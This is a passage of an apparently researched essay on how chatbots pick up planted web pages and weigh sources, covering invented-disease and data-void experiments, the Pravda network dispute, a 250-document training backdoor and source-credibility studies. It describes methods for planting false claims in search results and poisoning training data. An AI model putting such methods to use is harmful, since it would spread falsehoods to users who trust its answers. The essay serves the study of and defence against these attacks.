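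Two people would have to classify each page independently, recording who published it, who (if anyone) paid for it, whether readers could see who paid, and whether any journal involved does real peer review. They would also trace each statistic in an answer to its origin. Otherwise a news article that repeats AvePoint's 88.4% would count as independent journalism. The results should include paid or low-quality pages as a share of citations and of distinct pages, and the share of answers that cite them, since these figures can differ widely, as they do in GetCited's data.

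Unlabelled placements would still be missing. To identify them, the researchers could send each trade site a list of its articles that AI answers cited and ask which ones a vendor had paid for. Some sites would refuse, but the refusal rate would also be worth publishing.

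## Can a few planted pages change what models say?

ChatGPT might have described the candidate in Kalamazoo much the same way without the Kalamazoo Beacon. To test whether a page changes an answer, an experimenter has to publish a claim that no other page contains and see whether chatbots repeat it. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with subjects far from AI risk, such as an eye disease, a snack shop and a split keyboard.

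### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they began in early 2024 with two posts on the blogging site Medium. They then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, which posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May.

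Anyone who read the second preprint properly would have realised it was fake. Its participants are "fifty made-up individuals" with skin types Q to Z, on a scale that actually runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and its acknowledgments thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". But most of the jokes are in the methods and acknowledgments, and the abstract reads much like that of an ordinary clinical trial. The reference list also includes three invented earlier papers with "bixonimania" in their titles, so the disease appears to have a literature already.

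In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing only the symptoms. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

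The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence of its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. Both preprints had been online for almost two years when Preprints.org withdrew them on 10 April, three days after Nature reported the story. The withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

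A preprint server's name is a weak sign of credibility if the server will post a paper like this two days after receiving it, though Preprints.org labeled the paper as not peer-reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström had expected chatbots to pick up the word from the blogs, if at all, and was surprised that the preprints seemed to matter. But her team wrote about the same disease in both, so nobody can tell how much the preprint format added. Measuring that would require one invented disease that appears only on blogs and another that appears only in preprints. She also believes that the Cureus article made the models more confident, which is plausible, but its effect can't be separated from that of the blogs and preprints either.

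The chatbots' early answers about bixonimania almost certainly came from retrieval rather than training, unless the questions themselves supplied the details. The chatbots were describing it within weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally need months to turn newly collected text into a released model. The second preprint can't have caused those answers, because it appeared in May. Later answers could have come from either training or retrieval. Futurism reports that in 2026 ChatGPT called the disease "probably" made up and then, a few days later, said it was real. Such a quick change more likely reflects different search results, or chance, than a difference in training. Asking the same models with web search switched off would have settled whether the claim came from training or retrieval.

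### Ten invented topics

Bixonimania was a single case. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented ten harmless topics and wrote three public posts about each. They then asked ten AI search systems three questions about each topic every day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers. Four of the systems (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's) serve mainly English-speaking users, and six are Chinese. The researchers counted how many answers cited one of their posts and how many repeated an invented detail from it, such as a statistic.

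| Invented topic | Answers citing a planted post | Answers repeating a detail | Systems that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
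| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All ten | 32.4% | 28.8% | |

The "RSR mechanism", a technical-sounding abstract concept, is the closest of the ten to a new term in AI security, and its result was near the average. The storage box failed because the search systems misread its name and searched for something else.

Most of the variation comes from whether a system ever cited the posts on a given topic. The ten topics and ten systems make 100 pairs, and in 51 of them the system never cited the posts. In the other 49, it cited them in about two-thirds of its answers (680 of 1,029). DeepSeek never cited the posts on any topic. Someone who repeatedly asked one chatbot about the smart-home device would probably have seen the planted text often or never.

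Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 30.4% to 34.4% for the overall rate, which treats the 2,100 answers as independent. They aren't, because they cover only ten topics, with 210 answers on each. Treating the topics as the units widens the interval to roughly 21% to 44%.

An earlier experiment by the same team comes closer to AI risk. Some of its posts discussed whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and cited a nonexistent research firm as having found that AI tools already did 91.3% of junior developers' tasks. Many real pages discuss this question. Only three of the ten systems cited the posts. After each system's first citation, 16 of 85 answers cited the posts and three repeated an invented detail. Other posts described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented piece of rocket engineering with no competing pages. Eight systems cited those posts,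 and after each system's first citation, 129 of 205 answers cited them and 66 repeated a detail. The two topics differ in other ways, so competition from real pages may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers deleted these posts after eleven days. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was still citing the rocket posts four days later.

### Planted pages for sale

The organisations that Chinese state television exposed in March 2026 planted pages for money. Inventing an expert, as they did, takes even less money and effort than buying a CV, because no real person has to pay for an award or attend an interview.

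Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertise services of this general kind, eight of them in the Chinese market, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Many sell ordinary monitoring and editing, and their advertised client numbers are self-reported. The team also paid one seller $14 to write 13 public posts about an imaging technique the researchers had made up. The seller published them within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its false details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, and the posts had no competing pages on the topic.

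### Data voids

The invented topics were all data voids before the experimenters wrote about them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied such voids more systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation.

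The hosting site mattered most. Pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers, while the 15 pages on obscure new sites appeared in none of 135 answers. A paid article on a well-known trade site would presumably share that advantage. The features that GEO sellers recommend, such as statistics and an early summary, made no detectable difference. However, only ten of the 56 pages lacked them, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

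The type of claim also mattered. False claims attached to a recent event had the highest odds of appearing, about 3.6 times the average. Loaded questions about conspiracies had the lowest, about 0.3 times the average, perhaps because they triggered the chatbots' safeguards. Newly coined terms were close to average.

Users could do little to keep the planted page out of answers by asking sceptically. It appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But sceptical questions did draw more warnings. Among answers that cited or used the planted text, 41% of those to sceptical questions added some doubt, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions.

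An answer that cites the page and then calls it unverified still counts towards the 31%, so the figure measures exposure and is little evidence of belief. The questions also contained the planted term or claim, because the researchers assumed the user had already heard of it. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children would not have come across an invented one this way. Because every topic was a void, the experiment can't show how much harder it is to plant a claim on a subject with plenty of good pages.

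### Deliberate grooming or a lack of better pages?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that mass-translate pro-Russian stories. NewsGuard suggested that the network's operators were "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false claims so that models would absorb them in training or find them in searches.

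Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this a month later and got much lower numbers. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 treated the claim as unverified or disputed, and only four used the Pravda link to support it.

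The two teams chose different questions and scored the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that its count included some answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also criticize NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, which prevents others from rescoring the answers. Their own set had 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about claims that the media had widely debunked, and five about details so specific that only Pravda sites had covered them. They counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the claim.

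The types of question that produced the citations are more informative than either headline percentage. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 Pravda citations, the very specific questions produced the other 20, and questions about the three debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find nothing better, and that successful grooming would have shown up across all types of question.

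The first half of that conclusion fits the field experiments well, but the second half is weaker. A campaign that floods the web would also succeed mainly where nobody else has written anything, so both explanations predict the same pattern. The paper's better argument is that the network copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, which doesn't look like a plan to target voids. But in the 2026 experiments people deliberately planted pages in voids, and it worked, so showing that a void was involved doesn't rule out manipulation.

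These numbers also can't show whether the Pravda network has affected training, because a cited link is evidence of retrieval, not training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 didn't use a Pravda link as support, and those could have come from other pages, training or guesswork.

### Small amounts of false text in training

The evidence on training comes from experiments in which researchers add false text to a dataset and train a model on it. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models gave more harmful answers than models trained on clean text. The altered models did just as well on the standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

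A percentage may not be the right measure. In another 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, both for a small model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much text. If a fixed number of documents works at any scale, adding more clean data won't protect a model.

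That result may not carry over to false beliefs. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other document contradicted the planted ones. A false claim about a familiar subject has to compete with true ones. If 500 documents in a collection of a billion repeat a false claim, they make up 0.00005% of the collection. Those 500 are 0.5% of the documents on the subject if there are 100,000 in total, and 83% if there are only 600. I expect a claim's share of the documents on its subject to matter more than its share of the whole collection, which would make data voids as much of a problem in training as in search. Neither experiment tested this directly.

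### Are new AI risk terms data voids?

None of these teams tested a set of AI risk terms, so applying their results to AI risk is inference. Established terms are probably fairly safe. Thousands of pages discuss prompt injection, for example, and a few planted pages would have to compete with them, as the posts about junior programmers did.

A term coined last week has no such protection. One term that Guerra and colleagues made up, "algorithmic sanctuary zones", refers to places where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off, and it could easily pass for a real proposal in AI policy. A security company that names a new attack on AI agents is in the same position as those researchers, except that it probably has an established website and the attack may be real. It can also get people to ask about the term by using it in sales calls and conference talks. A customer who then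 asks a chatbot what the term means may get the company's own definition and its view of how serious the problem is. Safety researchers coin terms too, and a chatbot would be just as likely to repeat their definitions unchallenged.

Voids also exist within widely covered subjects, and these may matter more. The war in Ukraine is about as heavily covered as any topic, yet chatbots cited Pravda sites when the question was specific enough. The 80% ransomware figure filled a similar gap, because nobody else had published a count. Questions that ask for a percentage are probably the most likely to run into such a void, because a proper count costs much more than a survey of worried managers.

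The first days after an AI incident are probably another void, since the false claims about recent events did so well. Vendors often comment within hours, while investigators may need weeks to work out what happened.

Some voids close because the press covers the topic. A search for bixonimania now brings up articles about the hoax from Nature and other outlets. Someone would have to notice a misleading definition of a new attack and publish a correction, but few people have a reason to do that for a term that only one company uses.

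## Do models give more weight to reliable sources when they read them?

If a vendor names a new attack on AI agents and an independent lab publishes a sceptical page about it a few weeks later, a chatbot that searches for the term can find both. Whether the lab's page improves the answer depends on how the model weighs the two. Schuster, Gautam and Markert point out in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues of what evidence sways models examined relevance and style but not who supplied the evidence. Since that study, several teams have attributed the same claim to different sources and measured the effect. They used trivia, national statistics, invented facts, news stories and exam questions, but no claims about AI risk, so applying their results to that subject takes some inference.

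### The same claim under different names

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) built Learn2Discern, a test of source discernment, in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numeric answer, then tell it that a certain news site gave a different figure and ask "What do you think now?" They record both replies. The site's supposed figure is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so most of the claims are false.

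The 132 news sites are real, and each has a reliability score that combines several organisations' ratings and a popularity score based on links from other sites. The team picked 22 sites for each combination of two reliability levels and three popularity levels, which lets them separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity.

Say the question is what percentage of Americans gave a certain answer in a 1973 survey. The true figure is 40, and the model first answers 50. The experimenter tells it that a news site said 80, and it changes its answer to 60. The update is 10 points:

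update = |first answer − second answer|

source discernment = rank correlation between the update and the site's reliability score

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. Here it would be 1 if more reliable sites always caused larger updates, and 0 if reliability made no difference.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that how far a site moved a model's answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. They also compared pairs of sites that had made the same claim about the same question. The more reliable site moved the answer further in 51% or 52% of these pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

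The measures probably understate the effect somewhat. Updates are raw differences, so a question about a country's population produces a far bigger update than one about a spider's legs, whatever the source. This noise pulls the correlations toward zero. The paired comparison avoids that problem but counts ties as half, and models kept their first answer in almost half of all trials. Because neither flaw biases the results toward popularity over reliability, the finding that popularity counted for about twice as much is more robust than either correlation alone.

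The team also measured truth discernment, the correlation between the model's update and how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer. In the survey example, the first answer was 10 points off and the claim was 40 points off, so a model with good truth discernment would hardly have changed its answer.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct first answer |
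|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

Newer and larger models were generally better at truth discernment and at keeping correct answers, but they weren't consistently better at source discernment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on source discernment than their smaller "mini" versions, but GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o and no better than its own mini version.

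This pattern makes data voids a bigger problem. A model that already has a good idea of the right figure can reject a false one without considering its source. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate. Nobody has a good count of how many ransomware attacks use AI, so a model has little to compare the 80% figure with. It would have to judge the claim largely by who made it and how, and the newer models haven't improved at taking into account who made a claim.

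The models may have been right to ignore the names, since a user who types "this site said 80" might be lying. To check this, the team reran part of the test on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, either telling the models that they had searched the web and verified what the site said, or showing them the claim as a search result. Neither version made a detectable difference.

A site's general reliability may also be a poor guide to this kind of question, since a partisan news site can copy a World Bank statistic as accurately as anyone. That might justify models responding weakly to a source's reliability, but not responding more strongly to its popularity. Users still seem to want chatbots to consider reliability. Of 144 American chatbot users who rated the principle, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

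### Knowing which sites are reliable and acting on it

A model with low source discernment may lack information about which sites are reliable, or it may have that information and not use it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested which was the case by having models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer.

The models' ratings correlated 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models were moderately good at identifying reliable sites. Their updates correlated 0.46 with their own ratings, but the correlation would have been close to 1 if they had followed those ratings strictly. Information about reliability was therefore lost both when the models rated the sites and when they updated, and the updates correlated only 0.089 with the reference scores.

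Even 0.46 may overstate how much the models used what they knew about each site, because they rated the site after reading its claim. An absurd figure in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update, which would account for some of the agreement between them.

Asking for a rating first raised the score to 0.089, about three times the overall 0.03 but still very low. A second prompt told models to treat the claim as new evidence and to change their answers in proportion to the source's reliability. It also raised source discernment, but the models changed their answers too much, gave up correct ones more often, and scored lower on truth discernment. Telling a model to check first whether its original answer was right made it keep more correct answers, and asking it to reason step by step improved two of the measures related to truth.

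Weighing sources better does not necessarily improve answers much. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a small trial in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, judged how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, but it was already doing well on that test, and a question in a data void would leave more room for improvement.

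### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues found much clearer preferences. They showed 13 open models (with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Each model had to pick one, and the team measured how likely it was to choose each version, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. For example, a model that chose table A 50% of the time without sources, and 60% of the time when A was labeled as coming from a government agency and B from a social media user, would have a 10-point preference for the agency.

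Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured a table with a source over one without. Nothing the models had read could settle the question, but most still gave an answer when the team offered "Can't be answered" as a third option.

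Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources. They named their newspapers by putting made-up place names into common patterns such as "The … Herald". These papers had no readers, reporters or record of being right, but the models still preferred them to individuals. The Kalamazoo Beacon, one of the anonymous sites that promoted a congressional candidate, could have gained credibility with ChatGPT just because its name sounds like a local paper's.

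Repetition was enough to reverse the order. The team set a government agency against social media accounts, the source types the models had ranked highest and lowest, and gave the accounts' version extra support in different ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points |
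| Two accounts, named above a single copy | 6.2 points |

The models responded strongly when the same account repeated information, which adds no evidence, but only slightly when a second account gave the same information, which does. Most models even favored a table that was repeated without a source over one that appeared once with a source.

Rosenquist's short post about the 80% ransomware figure ran on at least three other sites. If the result from Schuster and colleagues carries over to web pages, two copies of the post in a set of search results could outweigh one page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An answering system could remove exact copies before the model reads them, but paraphrases would remain, and Schuster and colleagues did not test whether those have the same effect.

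Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually did not fully restore the original order. Extra training worked better. The team trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. In the comparison between government and social media sources, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. Developers could therefore fix the problem in principle, but the team showed this only for one small model reading tidy tables.

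### Why the two results don't conflict

Learn2Discern compares news sites with each other, and a site's name doesn't show how often the site is right, so the model has to recall its reputation. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the model only had to distinguish a civil registry from @GrantedMortal7505. The facts in that experiment were invented, so the model also had no prior answer, whereas a model in Learn2Discern had already given an answer and often faced a claim three times too high. A small shift in the odds between two options is also easier to detect than a small change in a number.

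Together, the two studies suggest that models respond to the kind of source and make little use of how often sources of that kind have been right. Schuster and colleagues couldn't check whether the preference for institutions makes answers more accurate, because the institutions in their study had no track record.

That would help anyone who pays for placement, because an article that a vendor bought on a trade news site carries the site's name, like the reporting around it. A popular site would help the vendor more, since popular sources had an advantage in both studies. A careful post on an independent researcher's personal blog would start at the bottom of the order. A statement from a government agency such as the NCSC would probably do well, as it should, unless it appeared among repeated copies of a different claim.

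Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is a poor way to learn which ones it gives more weight. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers matched the models' behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and clearly contradicted it in 38.

### Followers, founding dates and titles

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested credentials more broadly. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different sources, and asked which was higher quality. In some rounds they replaced the source's name with a credential, such as the source's follower count or age, or a journal's H5-index. A journal has an H5-index of 50 if 50 of its papers from the last five years have at least 50 citations each.

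The H5-index was the only one of these credentials with a consistent effect, and every model favoured higher values. Paid citations can also raise it, at least slightly. The seller who offered visa applicants a new article citing their work for $500 would raise the index of the journals those articles cite if he sold enough of them.

Some models favoured sources with more followers, and others favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between stories. By contrast, all the models that Schuster and colleagues tested leaned toward the account with more followers and the newspaper with the higher circulation. The results may differ because those models had to settle a factual disagreement instead of judging journalistic standards.

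A source's age also mattered, but its effect depended on the wording. Models often responded differently to an outlet described by its age in years than to one described by the equivalent founding year.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, most of the models gave slightly more weight to people with academic titles, so a "Dr" before a name on a vendor's blog probably won't change many answers on its own. Several weak signals might add up, and the profiles the visa applicants bought combine many of them, but none of these studies tested the signals together.

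Some of the models' preferences were sensible. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the models picked papers from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on how a source was named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to its rivals 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, apparently because it didn't recognise the handle. A model that relies on how a name looks might also accept a lookalike, and Khan and colleagues warn about such impersonation.

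A speaker's title can also matter more when the wording fits it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models meaningless statements in New Age language. Most rated the statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist, the reverse of what people do. When Guan rewrote the statements, still meaningless, with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", most of the models switched to the physicist. An article on AI security might likewise seem more credible to models if its jargon fits its author's job title.

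### Political skew

Developers sometimes suggest using a model to rate sources, so its ratings need to be fair as well as accurate. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did less well on the sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable.

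All three models rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models may be using politics as a shortcut. When they explained their ratings, names like "trump" and "biden" were among the most common words they picked out from the homepages of sites they rated unreliable. If many of the right-leaning sites they had read about were unreliable, this shortcut would be right fairly often but would still misjudge the reliable ones.

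The size of the skew is uncertain for several reasons. The smallest group in the comparison had only about 40 outlets. NewsGuard's ratings are human judgements, and they draw on things a homepage doesn't show, such as how an outlet corrects its errors. The models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) are also old.

Khan and colleagues found a skew in the same direction using a different kind of test. They had models choose among left, centre and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events, and most of the larger models preferred left and centre outlets. When the team swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices largely followed the names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

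How to regulate AI is a political question in the United States. A model with this skew could give too little weight to a conservative newspaper's accurate reporting on AI legislation and too much to a weak article from a liberal one.

Loru and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets as high, medium or low credibility. The models' ratings matched for more than 90% of the outlets rated high or low, but differed from each other on the medium ones. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the medium outlets unreliable, while Gemini rated about half unreliable. Trade sites that also run paid articles probably belong in the medium group too.

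### Advice from a source declared unreliable

A prompt can state how reliable a source is, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". They chose the hinted answers regardless of whether they were correct, and ran each question hundreds of times to compare how often the model picked the hinted answer with and without the hint.

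They measured the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance of picking an answer to 73%. A professor's hint raised the log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. Attributing the hint to "my dog" still raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, enough to take a 50% chance to about 90%.

The team then described the source as a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Such a predictor names answer C with probability r if C is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, its advice should therefore change the log-odds of C by

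ln(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the shift should be zero. Below 25%, the model should move away from the predictor's choice.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

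Qwen responded almost perfectly to a predictor with 95% accuracy, but it responded nearly as strongly to a useless one. When the prompt stated that the predictor was never right, Qwen still picked the predictor's answer 79% of the time, up from 49% without the hint. Gemma's rate rose from 49% to 73%.

Both models could follow an explicit hint against an answer, and moved away from C when told "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)". But they seem to have had trouble using a statement about the source as a reason to doubt its claim, which resembles the second failure in Learn2Discern.

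Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small positive average effect of about 0.44 in both models. In some of its reasoning, the model treated the suggestion as an instruction. A more realistic version placed the hint in an excerpt from an outside web page and warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should not rely on the excerpt's answer. The warning reduced the effect of the professor's hint from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to about 2.06 in Gemma. A shift of 1.71 would still raise an answer's probability from 50% to about 85%.

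If larger models behave similarly, a sponsorship label that remains on a page would reduce but not eliminate the page's influence. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the label "Promoted", which is a much milder warning than "untrusted".

### A visible track record, and the models nobody tested

Some evidence suggests that larger models do better when they are shown a source's record directly. In another experiment, Guan told the same six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two men in an imaginary village who forecast the river's level every week. A log listed each forecast beside the outcome. One man had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model put more confidence in the better forecaster's new claims about the river, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

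The contrast with Learn2Discern is sharpest for GPT-5, which was tested in both. It gave the better forecaster 19 points more on the river but barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones. The log gave the model direct evidence about the same thing it had to judge. The model has to know a news site's reputation from training, and that reputation may have little to do with the question.

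Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about the causes of other events in the village, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, although skill at predicting water levels is weak evidence of skill at explaining those events. Similarly, a security company can have an excellent record of finding software flaws without having any particular insight into whether AI systems will resist being shut down. A model that generalizes from the company's security record could overrate its views on loss of control.

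The newest large commercial models in any of these experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. The basic version of Learn2Discern required a number "and nothing else", Schuster and colleagues allowed no reasoning before the choice, and Guan ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Current chatbots can think for longer and open a second page to check a claim. That could help with a claim like the 80% ransomware figure, because its faults are visible to anyone who reads how the paper counted.

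## Do models learn during training which sources to believe?

The models in the Learn2Discern test could tell reliable news sites from unreliable ones moderately well, though they made little use of this ability. They must have learned it in training, but that doesn't mean the reliable sites influenced their training more. A model could learn from other sources that a tabloid is unreliable and still absorb the tabloid's claims.

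### What predicting the next word rewards

At each step of pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Training lowers the model's loss, the standard measure of its error, which is

loss = −log₂ P(next word | text so far)

averaged over the whole collection. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. If a page's wording or style gives away its source, the model can use that:

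P(next word | text so far) = sum over all sources of P(source | text so far) × P(next word | source, text so far)

A model can therefore lower its loss by learning what each source tends to say. Take an invented collection with 100 passages about the share of ransomware attacks that use AI. Eighty come from vendors and the trade sites that repeat them, and 90% of those give the share as "80%" while the rest call it "unknown". The other 20 come from independent researchers, with the proportions reversed. Three models could handle these passages as follows:

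| Model | Probability it gives to "80%" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the researchers | 10% | 2.50 bits |
| Ignores the source | 74% | 0.83 bits |
| Uses the source | 90% in vendors' text, 10% in researchers' text | 0.47 bits |

Training pushes the model toward the last row, where it continues vendors' text with the vendors' number and researchers' text with the rebuttal. The losses would be the same if the vendors were right. A user's plain question doesn't resemble either group's writing, so a model with no other cues would answer "80%" about 74% of the time. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant, which could change that.

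The truth of a claim affects the training loss where it helps the model predict other text. Suppose the collection also holds 1,000 reports by investigators on individual attacks, and 5% of them describe the use of AI. A model that expected AI in 80% of the reports would have an average loss of 2.22 bits on that detail, while one that expected it in 5% would have a loss of 0.29 bits. Training would teach the model the 5% rate. But the model can learn that rate and still repeat "80%" when it writes in the style of a vendor's blog, because the loss doesn't penalize the inconsistency.

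Some claims have many consequences in other text. The flaw in OpenClaw shows up in the software's code, its later fixes and the CVE register, and a model that has learned the flaw correctly will predict all of these better. AvePoint's figure of 88.4% has almost no consequences in other text, except on pages that repeat it. So the training objective probably does least to correct survey statistics, which vendors produce in large numbers.

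### Errors that agree with each other

How well does this pressure toward truth work in practice? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied frequencies would favour neither. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

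share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A share of 50% means no preference. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave correct solutions a share of 59.0%, while the smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a rule that altered only the first multiplication, for which the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions a share of 55.6%.

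The usual test would have exaggerated the effect. It measures how often the model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong one, and the largest model did so 87.4% of the time when the errors were random. With random errors, the model spreads probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer easily gets more than any one of them.

These were tiny models doing school maths, so the result may not carry over to web text. But a vendor's claim is closer to the false rule than to the random errors, because every site that copies a press release repeats the same number, whereas bloggers who misremember a statistic get it wrong in different ways.

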